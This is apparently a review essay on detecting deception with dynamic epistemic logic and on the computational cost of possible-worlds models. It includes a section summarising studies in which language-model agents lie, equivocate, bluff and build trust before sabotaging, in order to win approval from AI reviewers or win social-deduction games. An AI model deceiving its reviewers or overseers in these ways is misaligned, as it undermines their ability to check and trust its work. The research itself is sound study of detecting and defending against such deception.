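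All these scores measure whether a detector can identify Evil players, but knowing a player's side isn't enough to tell whether a particular remark is deceptive. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) tries to detect deception in single Avalon messages, which is harder because players on both sides may lie. This is closer to Jones's task, since he wants to know about one remark from Pratt. Saad and colleagues haven't tested their detectors outside Avalon, and they acknowledge that generated dialogue may lack the hesitations, changes of subject and emotional cues of human deception.

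### Using logic to check a language model's reasoning

Saad and colleagues couldn't check the belief entries because nobody had a record of what the Avalon players believed. Dynamic epistemic logic can provide such a record for simpler stories. Sileo and Lernould (2023) used it in *MindGames* to generate puzzles about who knows what and compute the correct answers. But a language model can reach a correct answer by guessing or faulty reasoning.

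*DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the logic to check each step. In one of its stories, John puts some chocolate in a drawer while Mary watches. After he leaves, she moves it to the table. Mary should now believe that John believes the chocolate is in the drawer. A program represents each sentence of the story as an event and applies the product update, which gives the correct nested belief after every sentence.

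The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes step-by-step answers to questions about 20,000 generated stories, and the logic program marks each step right or wrong.
2. Wu and colleagues train an eight-billion-parameter model on these marks, so that it can score the steps in new answers. They call it a verifier.
3. A small language model writes up to 1,024 answers to a new question. The verifier scores their steps, and the program adds up the scores of all the answers that reach the same conclusion and picks the conclusion with the highest total.

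The table shows the average accuracy of several small models across questions ranging from an object's actual location to beliefs nested four deep.

| Model | Single answer | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4% | 81.0% |

On the most deeply nested questions, Llama 3.2 3B improved from 36.8% to 75.0%. A majority vote among the answers didn't help, so the gains depended on the verifier. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Wu and colleagues report results from the best of four ways of combining the scores for each step.

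The verifier also helped on a separate set of human-written stories, though usually by less. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 84.8% to 88.8%. The smallest model's average also rose, but its score on the false-belief questions fell from 14.5% to 12.5%.

Wu and colleagues tested false belief, not deception. John is wrong because he left the room, not because anyone misled him. Characters in some of the stories make false claims, but a fixed rule determines who believes them. In the prompt's example, Liam moves some celery to a red bathtub and later announces that it is in a white one. Under the rule, a listener believes any speaker who left the room after the listener did, so Chloe, who left before Liam, has to believe him. The model has to infer what everyone believes after the announcement, but never whether Liam is lying.

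### How untrained hearers respond to deception

Language models already act as hearers in systems where one program reviews another's work. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such reviewers can be influenced. One agent asked another to approve a data-protection proposal, a piece of code or a research report. Each request had a flaw that justified rejecting it. The reviewer could consult the relevant policy, and the two agents could exchange up to eight messages.

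Instructing the first agent to deceive raised the approval rate by about 31 percentage points. The increase was about 36 points when Smith and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent made a false claim and later admitted it. Some of the effect came from repeated attempts. An agent told to deceive could try again after a rejection, while runs without that instruction ended at the reviewer's first decision.

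In runs where the agent had instructions to deceive, reviewers approved 43% of those with a false claim and 27% of those without one. The gap was large for data protection (48% versus 16%) but small for code review (48% versus 44%). Approval is only indirect evidence that the reviewer believed the claim. The agents also chose when to make false claims, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

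In code review, many approvals without a false claim rested partly on statements the first agent couldn't have known to be true, such as which traffic a server would admit. The reviewers then repeated these statements as facts. Smith and colleagues didn't count them as false because nothing in the materials contradicted them, but making such statements is close to bluffing.

The reviewers handled threats much better. When they rejected a request after being threatened, they pointed out the coercion 80% of the time and said it had no bearing on their decision 77% of the time. A reviewer can recognize a threat from the words alone but has to check a false claim against something else.

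Games between language models are another source of evidence. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had Llama 3.2 models play 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, in which a crew tries to complete tasks while hidden impostors kill its members. The impostors won more often than the crews. Crews that talked more were no more likely to win, but voting players out did help them.

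Only 2.2% of the deceptive remarks were outright falsehoods, while 91.2% were equivocation, such as a player saying that he was near a room but didn't really see what happened. A detector that looks for false statements would catch few of them. The categories are not clear-cut, though. Two people who classified a sample of 50 remarks agreed on 73% of them.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) objects that games played entirely in text exclude non-verbal deception. It describes a version of Among Us set in the video game Minecraft, where agents can see one another and mislead through actions as well as words. A detector trained only on dialogue would miss the misleading actions.

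People who know each other can also draw on experience. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, let GPT-5.1 agents play Avalon repeatedly and remember earlier games. The agents developed reputations, and the two players with the best reputations joined 46% more teams than the two with the worst. In matched sets of 60 games, the Evil side won 40 when the agents had memories and 48 when they didn't. This suggests memory helps the Good side, but a difference of eight games could be due to chance.

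The agents learned everyone's role after each game, so they could see which of their suspicions had been right, but Jones may never find out whether Pratt was sincere. Deceivers can also use a good reputation. Evil agents given more time to reason passed early quests to build trust before sabotaging later ones in 9 of 12 games, compared with 27 of 76 games among agents that reasoned less.

### Making changes of belief open to inspection

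None of these studies lets an observer see why a language model believed what it heard. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that each agent keep an explicit record of its beliefs outside the language model. By a belief they mean a stored commitment that guides what the agent does, and they don't claim that language models believe things as people do. Each entry records five things:

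- how strongly the agent holds the belief
- how uncertain it is
- the evidence for it
- how reliable the source is
- how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation.

The 2011 framework also tagged beliefs with their source and strength. In Li and colleagues' system, a language model reads each message and proposes changes to the record. A separate check, which they call a cognitive firewall, blocks any large change that exploits a vulnerable belief without enough evidence. Suppose an assistant tells a nervous investor that visionary leaders see volatility as the price of dominance. The firewall should block the change because the assistant has flattered him without giving new evidence about the investment.

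Another example comes from Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the wolves among them. One wolf accuses his partner, and the villagers vote the partner out. They trust the accuser because he was right, but he told the truth only to gain their trust. An agent with separate entries for evidence and reliability could accept that the partner was a wolf without concluding that the accuser is good. Li and colleagues also want agents to discount agreement among speakers who may be coordinating, since repeating a claim from the same source adds no evidence.

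Such a record would show Jones that Pratt has offered no evidence of cronyism. He could leave his opinion of Smith unchanged without deciding whether Pratt was lying, bluffing or mistaken. That would protect him from a false belief, but he still wouldn't know how to respond to Pratt. The method also depends on a language model to judge the evidence and the source, and a skilled liar may fabricate both.

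Li and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on a benchmark of deception involving images and text. The share of a model's responses that another model judged unsafe fell from 67.9% to 8.2%, and the prototype wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 further cases where attackers tried to make an agent use harmful tools, the agent chose such a tool in 6.5% of cases without the prototype and in none with it. These tests measure unsafe responses and actions, not whether an agent can recognise a lying speaker. The results for the Werewolf example come from a simulation in which Li and colleagues assumed the patterns of behaviour.

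They accept that an extra layer may accumulate errors of its own and bring little benefit in short, harmless conversations. It could also help a manipulator by recording which beliefs are easiest to change.

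## Does a definition of lying yield a test for it?

Bridewell and Isaac accepted that logicians could define deception, but objected that nobody had turned the definitions into a way to detect it. A logician might reply that an exact definition is already a kind of test, because a hearer can compare each statement with it. A small possible-worlds model shows how much the hearer would learn from that comparison.

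### What a hearer learns from the definitions alone

Suppose Jones knows van Ditmarsch's definitions of truthful statements, lies and bluffs, but has no opinion about why Smith got the job or what Pratt thinks. Pratt then says that Smith got it through cronyism, and Jones thinks this could be any of the three. There are six possible worlds, because Pratt may believe the claim, disbelieve it or have no opinion, and in each case the claim may be true or false. The table shows which kind of statement Pratt is making in each world.

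| Pratt's opinion | If it was cronyism | If it was merit |
|---|---|---|
| It was cronyism | Truthful | Truthful, but mistaken |
| It was merit | Lie, but true by accident | Lie |
| None | Bluff | Bluff |

The product update pairs each of the six worlds with each of the three kinds of statement, then drops the pairs in which Pratt's opinion doesn't meet the statement's precondition. Exactly one precondition holds in each world, so six of the eighteen pairs remain.

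The arrows don't change either, so the new drawing is the old one with a label on each dot. Jones had an arrow from every world to every world, and he considers every kind of statement possible, so he now has an arrow from every pair to every pair. Pratt knows his own opinion, so his arrows join only worlds in the same row of the table. Each row contains only one kind of statement, so all his arrows remain.

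Jones's beliefs about Smith and about Pratt's opinion therefore don't change. He can conclude that if Pratt thinks Smith earned the promotion, then Pratt lied, but that only restates the definition. The argument also works if Jones starts with opinions of his own, because he keeps the arrows he had. After the statement, he believes that Pratt lied if and only if he already believed that Pratt thought the story was false (B_b B_a ¬p).

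The definitions do provide one test when a speaker contradicts himself. Suppose Pratt says that it was cronyism and later says that it wasn't. If he believes it was, his second statement is a lie. If he believes it wasn't, his first is a lie. If he has no opinion, both are bluffs. As long as Pratt hasn't changed his mind in between, Jones can conclude that he was untruthful at least once, even if Jones doesn't know which case applies.

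A liar can pass this test by keeping his statements consistent, and an honest speaker can fail it if he doesn't notice that his statements conflict. Van Ditmarsch leaves such speakers out by assuming that everyone sees all the consequences of what they believe. The patient with the Tylenol allergy may not have known what Vicodin contains.

If Jones allows only for truthful statements, he becomes the trusting hearer and will believe a lie as long as he also thinks Pratt is well informed.

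According to van Ditmarsch and colleagues, whether a hearer believes everything a speaker says or learns nothing from it depends on the rules the hearer thinks the speaker is following. In public life, people usually assume the rule "only speak the truth". In Liar's Dice, everyone knows the rule is "say anything in order to improve your payoff". When the researchers programmed the game, they represented a player's claim to have tossed heads only as a change in the money at stake. Her opponent learns how the coin landed only if he challenges her and they lift the cup. In both settings, the researchers decided in advance how far the hearer would trust the speaker.

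### How Bill catches Anne

The logicians' best reply is that hearers often know more than Jones does here. Bill does, for example, in the riddle where his number and Anne's are one apart and the lowest possible number is 0. When Anne opens by saying, "I know your number," Bill's own number determines whether he can tell if she is lying.

| Anne's number | Bill's number | Anne's statement | What Bill concludes |
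|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | True | She has 0, which is correct |
| 2 | 1 | Lie | She has 0, which is wrong |
| 2 | 3 | Lie | She is lying |
| 4 | 3 | Lie | She is lying |

At the start, Anne can know Bill's number only if she has 0, because every other number has two neighbours. If Bill has 3, he can rule out that she has 0. If he has 1, she may have 0 and be telling the truth, so he believes her.

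If Anne has 2, she can't tell whether her lie will work, because Bill may have 1 or 3. If she had 4, she would know it would fail, because Bill would have 3 or 5 and catch her either way. Van Ditmarsch remarks that this gives Bill, if he has 3, some reason to think that Anne has 2. Van Ditmarsch calls this reasoning informal. It depends on Anne wanting Bill to believe her, and van Ditmarsch's logic leaves out such intentions.

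In another version of the riddle, Bill is the liar. Anne has 2, Bill has 3, and the conversation goes as follows:

1. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, so everyone now knows that she doesn't have 0.
2. Bill falsely says that he knows hers. If he had 1, this would be true, because he could now work out that she has 2.
3. Anne believes him, concludes that he has 1, and says that she knows his number.

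Bill can see that Anne is wrong. He also infers that she has 2, because with 4 she would have caught his lie. His claim to know her number was false when he made it but has since become true, so anyone who checked it now would find nothing wrong.

According to van Ditmarsch, Bill knows that Anne's last statement was an honest mistake and not a lie. But this assumes that Anne is sincere. If Anne's number were 4, she could have seen through Bill's lie and then claimed to know his number to fool him in return.

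Bill can reach firm conclusions because the shared rules give him knowledge, which, unlike the beliefs Jones has to rely on, can't be wrong. K_b p means "b knows that p". A hearer can identify a lie if he knows that the speaker knows her statement is false (K_b K_a ¬p), and a mistake if he knows that it is false but that she believes it (K_b(¬p ∧ B_a p)). Van Ditmarsch points out that many games and computer networks start with such shared rules.

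Software can do the reasoning when the rules are fixed. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) applies public announcement logic to a puzzle in which wise men must work out the colour of their own spots from one another's announcements. The software can also handle a version with a false announcement, by finding either a proof or a counterexample.

### What contradictions miss

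Bill catches Anne because her statement contradicts what he knows. Jones can also look for contradictions, but he has to compare Pratt's statements with his own fallible opinions. Suppose Jones again believes that Smith earned the promotion. He also knows that Smith flatters Bartleby, but not whether Smith ever threatened to resign.

| What Pratt says | What the remark really is | Does it contradict Jones's opinion? |
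|---|---|---|
| It was cronyism | A lie | Yes |
| It was cronyism | An honest mistake | Yes |
| It was cronyism | The truth, and Jones is wrong | Yes |
| Smith threatened to resign | A lie | No |
| Smith flatters Bartleby | Paltering | No |

Jones can't tell the lie from the honest mistake by comparing the story with what he thinks Pratt believes. Like the sceptical hearer's, his verdict would depend on whether he already thought someone might have misled Pratt. He has the same evidence in both cases, so no rule for handling contradictions can make him right in both.

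This check also fails to detect paltering, because only what Pratt implies contradicts Jones's opinion, and Jones can't use the definitions of lying and bluffing to work out what a remark implies.

A contradiction also doesn't show which belief to give up. Van Ditmarsch illustrates this with the film *The Invention of Lying*, set in a world where nobody has ever told a lie. A man with $300 in his bank account tells the clerk that he has $800. Her screen shows $300, but she decides that the computer must be wrong and gives him $800. She notices the contradiction but doesn't consider that he might be lying.

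Skilled liars can avoid contradictions, and may even arrange for the facts to support their lies. *Changing Agents and Ascribing Beliefs in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Singh, Lodaya and Khemani, 2022) analyses the children's story *The Gruffalo*, in which a mouse scares off a fox by inventing a monster called the gruffalo, and then meets a real one. The mouse claims to be the most dangerous creature in the jungle, and takes the gruffalo to see the fox. The fox runs away from the gruffalo, but the gruffalo thinks the fox is running from the mouse. Everything the gruffalo sees fits the lie, so checking the facts makes it more confident in a false belief.

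### Speakers who always lie or always tell the truth

Contradictions are much more useful if a speaker's honesty never varies. Logic puzzles often feature people who always tell the truth and people who always lie. Fenrong Liu and Yanjing Wang built a form of DEL in which formulas can refer to such types of speaker, an approach that van Ditmarsch calls promising. They define each type by what the speaker is allowed to say:

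- A truth-teller may say only what she knows to be true.
- A liar may say only what she knows to be false.
- A bluffer may say anything.

A bluffer in this sense may have a firm opinion, unlike a bluffer in van Ditmarsch's logic, who has none.

Suppose Jones knows that Pratt is either a truth-teller or a liar. Jones can find out which by asking whether Smith works at the firm, since they both know that Smith does. A truth-teller has to say yes and a liar has to say no. After this one question, Jones can interpret everything else Pratt says. If Pratt is a liar and says Smith was hired through cronyism, Jones can infer that Pratt knows Smith earned the job.

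If Pratt may also be a bluffer, the question is less useful, because a yes rules out a liar but could come from either a truth-teller or a bluffer. Jones can keep asking questions whose answers he knows, and a false answer would expose a bluffer. But no question is certain to expose him, because a bluffer may happen to answer correctly every time.

Other speakers can sometimes help identify a liar. In the "Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever", which the philosopher George Boolos published, one god always tells the truth, one always lies and one answers at random. They reply "da" or "ja", but the questioner doesn't know which means yes and which means no. He has to identify all three gods with three questions. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists a program that uses agent types to verify a solution.

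The solution depends on the gods knowing one another's types. Liu and Wang prove that there is no solution if each god knows only his own. The questioner may, for example, identify the truth-teller but be unable to tell the liar from the bluffer. The truth-teller can't tell them apart either, so he can't help. The other two know by then which is which, but the questioner can't tell which of them is bluffing.

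These logics do provide a method of detecting liars, and *Reasoning about Agent Types*, an abstract for a conference talk, describes knowledge of agent types as crucial in social communication. But the method works because the speaker's type links his answer to an easy question with his answer to a difficult one, and most people lie about some things and not others. A sensible liar would admit that Smith works at the firm and then lie about the promotion. If Pratt can change type from one statement to the next, his answer to the test question is no evidence about his next remark, and Jones again can't use the definitions to tell whether Pratt is lying.

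### Ranking the explanations

Plausibility orderings don't require speakers to be consistent. A hearer considers every explanation possible but ranks them by plausibility, and believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds that remain. Van Ditmarsch's revising hearer does this, and lets the ranking of the kinds of statement override earlier opinions about the facts.

To see how much depends on the ranking, suppose Jones is sure that Pratt either knows why Smith got the job or has no opinion. Jones finds the remaining worlds equally plausible. Pratt says the reason was cronyism.

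| What Jones ranks first | What he concludes about Pratt | What he concludes about the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful statements | He is sincere | It was cronyism |
| Lies | He is lying | Smith earned it |
| Bluffs | He has no opinion | Nothing |
| No kind above the others | Nothing | Nothing |

Pratt's words are the same in every row, and each verdict on him repeats the ranking Jones started with. The logic works out how that ranking affects Jones's belief about the promotion, which could be useful if he had a good reason for the ranking, but it doesn't supply the reason. Van Ditmarsch's ranking, which favours truthful statements, may be right on average, but Jones needs to know whether to make an exception for Pratt.

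The revising hearer can also be remarkably gullible, because he puts the kind of statement ahead of how plausible its content is. Van Ditmarsch takes the title of his paper from a Brothers Grimm tall tale in which a crab chases a running hare. A hearer who ranks truthful statements first will conclude that the storyteller believes the tale, however unlikely the hearer thought that was beforehand, unless he had ruled it out completely. With this ordering, he cannot weigh a very unlikely story against a slightly less likely lie.

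A hearer could get a better ranking from a speaker's motives, as Bridewell and Isaac propose, or from estimates of how often such speakers lie. Van Ditmarsch suggests that the hearer could also keep a record of the lies he has detected or suspected and adapt to it, but leaves this for future research. It could work well in the number game, where some lies are certain. In ordinary conversation, Jones would first need a way to recognise Pratt's earlier lies, or his record would consist largely of his own suspicions.

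### Was the objection right?

In their 2011 objection, Bridewell and Isaac cited the work of Sakama, Caminada and Herzig as an example. That work defines lies, and the criticism of it is fair. Van Ditmarsch, however, writes that "agents can detect lies, as in the consecutive numbers game". His manuscript dates from 2011, but he later revised it and cites work from 2012, so it is unclear whether Bridewell and Isaac could have known the example. Either way, Bill's method would not have helped a physician without rules that excluded every honest explanation.

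The claim that epistemic logics struggle to detect deception is no longer true of the whole tradition. In Liu and Wang's logic, a hearer can identify liars by questioning them. Computer scientists have also used related logics to study whether an agent who knows a communication protocol in advance can detect a particular lie while the protocol is running. In both cases, the hearer has reliable information about how speakers are supposed to behave.

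The objection still seems to hold for ordinary conversation. Much of the later work has made the logic better at representing deception. Singh and colleagues, for instance, extend event models so that an announcement can introduce a new agent, including a fictitious one. Their model describes how the fox comes to believe in a gruffalo that the mouse has made up. The fox's only arrow leads to the event in which the gruffalo is real, so the fox can't consider that the mouse may be lying.

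The derivation with six worlds shows that the definitions alone are not enough to detect a lie, except when a speaker contradicts himself. An experiment could settle whether a detector built on DEL can work with other information. Researchers would give a program transcripts of conversations in which the speakers had marked their own lies, as the Diplomacy players did for Wongkamjan and colleagues. The program could use general knowledge and a method for ranking explanations, but nobody could tell it in advance which speakers to distrust.

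To refute the objection, the program would have to find lies that contradict neither the speaker's other statements nor anything the hearer knows, without accusing many honest speakers. It would also have to do better than a simpler program with the same knowledge and ranking method but no possible-worlds model, which would show that working through what each person believes about the others had helped to expose lies that the ranking alone missed. If the two programs did equally well, the success would be due to the ranking.

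## Are possible-worlds models too slow for a conversation?

Bridewell and Isaac's other complaint, that possible-worlds models are impractical to compute with during a conversation, was only a conjecture in 2011. Logicians have since proved that some of the computations are extremely hard in the worst case, and programmers have found ways to avoid listing every world.

### What a conversation demands

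Bridewell and Isaac wanted a program to draw its inferences in real time and to store other people's beliefs explicitly, where its rules of inference could use them. For a program that advises Jones, real-time use comes to five requirements:

- It answers before Jones has to speak, which leaves a second or two.
- It takes in each new remark without working through the whole conversation again.
- Its model stays small as the conversation gets longer.
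- It keeps beliefs where its rules can find them, so it doesn't have to search thousands of worlds to find out what Pratt thinks of Smith.
- It goes on working after a contradiction, since lies and honest mistakes both produce them.

Logicians have made some progress with contradictions. The trusting hearer can end up believing everything, but van Ditmarsch's sceptical hearer keeps his own opinion. Chow adds a step to each update that keeps a misinformed hearer's beliefs consistent. Whether possible-worlds models can meet the other four requirements depends on how much computation they need.

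### What logicians have proved

Complexity theorists measure how a program's work grows as the problem gets larger. If the program runs in polynomial time, doubling the size of the problem multiplies the work by no more than a fixed factor, such as four or eight. If the work grows exponentially, adding a single item can double it.

Two problems matter here. Model checking means computing whether a formula is true in a given model, for example whether Jones believes that Pratt is lying after the last three remarks. Satisfiability means computing whether any model makes a formula true. Jones would face this problem if he wanted to know whether Pratt's account of who told whom what could be true.

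| Version of the logic | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcements only | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Event models | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

The results for event models come from *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013). PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general algorithm for them or expects to find one. NEXPTIME-complete problems are harder still, and provably have no general polynomial-time algorithm. The NEXPTIME-completeness result holds only if formulas can also describe a choice between events, as in "p will be true whichever of these two things happens".

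Updating a model after a public announcement takes little computation because it only deletes worlds. But public announcement logic can't represent a lie, so Jones needs event models, which take a lot of computation.

Aucher and Schwarzentruber also give a model-checking algorithm that needs little memory. It keeps the original model and the list of events rather than building the updated model, and it traces possible histories one at a time to answer each question. This doesn't save time, because the program must go back through the whole conversation for every question. A program could instead use axioms like van Ditmarsch's to translate the question into one about earlier beliefs, but with event models the translated formula can be exponentially longer.

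Simplifying the conversation doesn't necessarily make model checking easy. De Haan and van de Pol (2018), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, found a case solvable in polynomial time, but it allows only one agent, events that never change the facts, and questions that specify exactly which event occurred. If the question leaves open which of several events occurred, as it must for a hearer who can't tell a lie from the truth, the problem is PSPACE-complete even with one agent.

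With two agents, the problem remains PSPACE-complete even when there are only three basic facts and every event is a semi-private announcement. In such an announcement, some agents learn which of two statements is true, and the others see only that those agents have learned it. For example, Ayla tosses a coin and looks at it while Blair watches her look. Ordinary conversations contain many events like this.

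### What makes the updates hard

Van de Pol and colleagues wanted to know which feature of reasoning about other minds makes it difficult. They studied a problem they call Dynamic Belief Update, in which the input is a starting model, a series of event models and a statement. The task is to determine whether the statement is true after all the events.

Their example has the same form as the story of the chocolate in the drawer. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The event model for the move has two events, because Sally thinks the marble is still in the basket.

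This problem is PSPACE-complete in general. The proof encodes puzzles of the form "for every value of x there is a value of y such that the following is true", a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Each update doubles the number of true-or-false combinations in the model, and belief operators represent "for every" and "there is".

A problem that is hard in general may be easy when some feature of it is small. Van de Pol and colleagues give the example of a travelling salesman who needs the shortest route through a set of cities. This is very hard in general, but almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle, and still fairly easy if only a few lie inside it. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if all the explosive growth in running time depends on one such feature, so a program can handle large inputs as long as the feature stays small.

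Van de Pol and colleagues tested seven features of belief updates, alone and in combination. The table shows the main results, which rest on standard assumptions in complexity theory.

| What stays small | Is the problem tractable? |
|---|---|
| Depth of nested belief | No |
| Number of agents | No |
| Number of events in each update (e) | No |
| Number of updates (u) | No |
| Both e and u | Yes |

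Limiting nesting isn't enough to make these models fast, although many cognitive scientists suspected that nesting was what made reasoning about other minds so demanding. One of the proofs shows why, using a single agent and a single starting world. Each update splits every world in two, one where a certain fact is true and one where it is false. After m updates there are 2^m worlds, which cover every combination of m facts. A few more updates mark the combinations that satisfy a list of conditions, and the program then only has to answer a very short question about the result. The number of combinations makes the problem hard, even though the example involves no reasoning about anyone else's thoughts.

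Top et al. (2024) report that people's nested reasoning often stops at the second level. A program could stop there too and still match the depth of most people's reasoning, but its worst cases would remain intractable. (In the nested probabilistic models, by contrast, each extra level multiplies the work.) Van de Pol and colleagues left two combinations of features unresolved, so limiting depth might still help when combined with several other limits.

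Limiting e and u together works because it limits how much the model can grow. The product update pairs each world with each event, so one update multiplies the number of worlds by at most e. After u updates, the model has at most e^u times as many worlds as it started with. A program can build this model and check the statement in time polynomial in the size of the model and the statement. Merging all the updates into one event model doesn't help, because the merged model may need e^u events.

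Van de Pol and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that people consider only a few steps of change at once, and only a few things that might have happened at each step, but they say this needs empirical research. In a conversation, the number of updates, u, goes up with every remark. A program can avoid repeating old updates by storing its latest model, but then that model has to stay small.

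### Twenty facts that Bartleby may have overheard

Suppose Jones and Pratt go through twenty facts about the office that they both already know, such as who leaves early on Fridays. Bartleby can see them talking, but Jones can't tell which remarks he hears. Each remark needs an event model with two events. In one, Bartleby hears the fact, and the precondition is that the fact is true. In the other, he hears nothing, which can happen in any world. Jones considers both events possible whichever one occurs. Bartleby knows whether he heard the remark, so his accessibility relation links each event only to itself.

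Jones initially considers only one world possible. All twenty facts are true there, so both events can take place in it, and the first remark turns it into two worlds. The second remark makes four. Jones considers 1,024 worlds possible after ten remarks and 1,048,576 (2^20) after twenty. The whole model is even larger because it also includes worlds for Bartleby's own doubts.

A program can often shrink a model by merging worlds that have the same facts and in which everyone has the same beliefs. It can't merge these worlds because Bartleby knows different facts in each one, assuming he knew none of them beforehand and can't infer one from another. The growth depends on the facts being different. If Jones and Pratt had repeated one fact twenty times, the program could reduce Jones's possibilities to two, one in which Bartleby knows the fact and one in which he doesn't.

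Suspecting a lie doesn't make a model grow in this way. Each remark could be truthful, a lie or a bluff, so e is 3, and the limit after twenty remarks is 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) times the original size. But exactly one of the three preconditions holds in each world, so the model stays the same size however long Pratt talks.

Suspicion instead makes the starting model larger. If Jones has no opinion about a claim or about what Pratt thinks of it, he needs six worlds, as in the earlier example about cronyism. If Pratt makes twenty unrelated claims, Jones needs 6^20 worlds, or about 3.7 quadrillion, to cover every combination. He could use a separate six-world model for each claim, making 120 worlds in all, but then he couldn't represent the connections between claims that a hearer needs to detect lies, such as that if Pratt is lying about Smith's promotion, he is probably also lying about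 Smith's expenses.

These examples support Bridewell and Isaac's complaint against any program that lists worlds one by one. But they were designed to make the model grow, and many updates add far fewer worlds. Aucher and Schwarzentruber model a letter in which Wellington tells Blücher that he wants to attack Napoleon at dawn. The letter arrives, but Wellington doesn't know that it has. The update has two events, yet the model grows only from two worlds to three, because the letter can't arrive in a world where Wellington doesn't want to attack. When two people talk behind a closed door and there is no doubt about who heard what, the model may not grow at all.

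### Describing worlds without listing them

A program can reason about worlds without listing them. SMCDEL, a 2016 model checker for dynamic epistemic logic, stores each set of worlds as a binary decision diagram, as Mulhern explains in *Epistemic Logic with SMCDEL*. This is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the facts, in which branches that continue in the same way share boxes. If a set has a regular structure, a small diagram can describe an enormous number of worlds.

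The user gives SMCDEL a list of yes-or-no variables, a law that says which combinations are possible, and a list of the variables that each agent can observe. The gossip example needs forty variables, two for each of the twenty facts: whether it is true and whether Bartleby heard it. The law has twenty rules, such as "if Bartleby heard fact 7, then fact 7 is true". Jones observes the facts, and Bartleby observes what he heard. This short description covers all 1,048,576 of Jones's possibilities and Bartleby's doubts.

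To work out where Jones knows that p, the program takes the set of worlds where p is false, finds every world from which Jones has an arrow into that set, and removes those worlds. It does this with a few operations on diagrams, without visiting each world individually.

Mulhern reports that SMCDEL can handle models with thousands or millions of states, which previous tools could not. This doesn't establish that an answer would arrive before Jones has to speak, because a count of states doesn't measure time. The savings also depend on the structure of the problem. Twenty unrelated doubts have a very regular structure, but the diagrams could be much larger if what Bartleby heard depended on where everyone was standing and who was whispering to whom. The worst cases remain PSPACE-complete however a program stores its worlds.

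Still, SMCDEL weakens the 2011 complaint, because it starts with every possibility and can nevertheless store very little.

### Belief bases

Lorini and Romero (2019), in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, come closer to what Bridewell and Isaac wanted. They give each agent a belief base, a list of the statements it explicitly believes. These can include statements about other agents' beliefs, to any depth. The agent implicitly believes whatever follows from its list together with the information everyone shares.

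Possible worlds still determine what an agent implicitly believes, but the program doesn't store them. A situation counts as possible for Jones if everything on his list is true in it. In the gossip example, Jones's list contains the twenty facts and no entries about whether Bartleby knows them. Situations in which Bartleby knows a fact and situations in which he doesn't are therefore both possible for Jones, and the program doesn't have to store anything extra to represent Jones's uncertainty.

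Lorini and Romero criticise standard event models for duplicating the model whenever someone receives private information, with one copy for those who noticed and another for those who didn't. The model therefore grows exponentially as private messages accumulate. With belief bases, a private message only adds entries to the lists of those who noticed it. Satisfiability in Lorini and Romero's logic remains PSPACE-complete after they add actions, but it is NEXPTIME-complete for event models.

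In an example of the logic, a robot and a human are on opposite sides of a table. The robot has two boxes, one holding a black ball and the other a grey ball. It moves the black ball to the second box while the human watches. Both then believe the ball is there, and the robot also believes that the human believes it. After the human moves away, the robot moves the grey ball to the first box. The human forms no belief about this move, and the robot doesn't ascribe one to her. A hearer needs these inferences to keep track of who knows what.

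The logic achieves its efficiency by allowing only simple actions. Each action makes one fact true or false, and a list supplied in advance states who sees whom. Anyone who sees an action believes its result, so the logic cannot represent lies.

The lists can also become inconsistent, because observers add new beliefs without removing old ones. Suppose the human watches the robot put a ball into a box and then take it out again. Her list now includes both that the ball is in the box and that it isn't. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so she implicitly believes everything, and a program could no longer rely on her implicit beliefs. Lorini and Romero planned to add updates that keep the lists consistent. A program that listens to liars would need these updates even more than a robot that moves balls.

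### Epistemic planning

Researchers in epistemic planning have also had to implement these models. An epistemic planner looks for a series of actions that leaves certain agents with certain beliefs, for example that Jones knows about the promotion but Pratt doesn't know that Jones knows. The planner has to update a model for every action it tries, so slow updates become a problem for it sooner than for a hearer.

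One way to reduce the computation is to restrict what the planner can store. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) note in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* that some planners use less expressive languages for efficiency, while the few that reason without restrictions are often too slow to be practical. Lorini and Romero mention models for robots that allow beliefs about beliefs but nothing deeper.

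The choice of restriction matters for detecting deception. A planner could save a lot of work by storing only definite beliefs, such as "Pratt believes that Smith earned the promotion", and no statements containing "or". But after a suspicious remark, Jones's best conclusion may be that Pratt is either lying or mistaken. Without "or", he would have to choose one explanation or record neither.

Briglia and colleagues try to reduce the number of models that an unrestricted planner has to examine. They trained a graph neural network, which takes a diagram of dots and arrows as its input, to estimate how many actions separate a possible-worlds model from the goal. The planner examines the most promising models first. They compared this with a search that tries all short plans before longer ones. The table gives results for 66 problems that the network hadn't seen during training. The averages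 cover only problems that both methods solved, and leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| | Plain search | Search guided by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 61 | 59 |
| Average number of models examined | 242 | 64 |
| Average time | 922 ms | 1,001 ms |

The guided search examined about a quarter as many models but was no faster, because the network took time to assess each one. Briglia and colleagues expect to speed up the search by assessing models in batches. When they trained a network on two types of problem and tested it on all six, the network reduced the number of models only from 389 to 288, and the average time rose from about 1.4 to 4.1 seconds.

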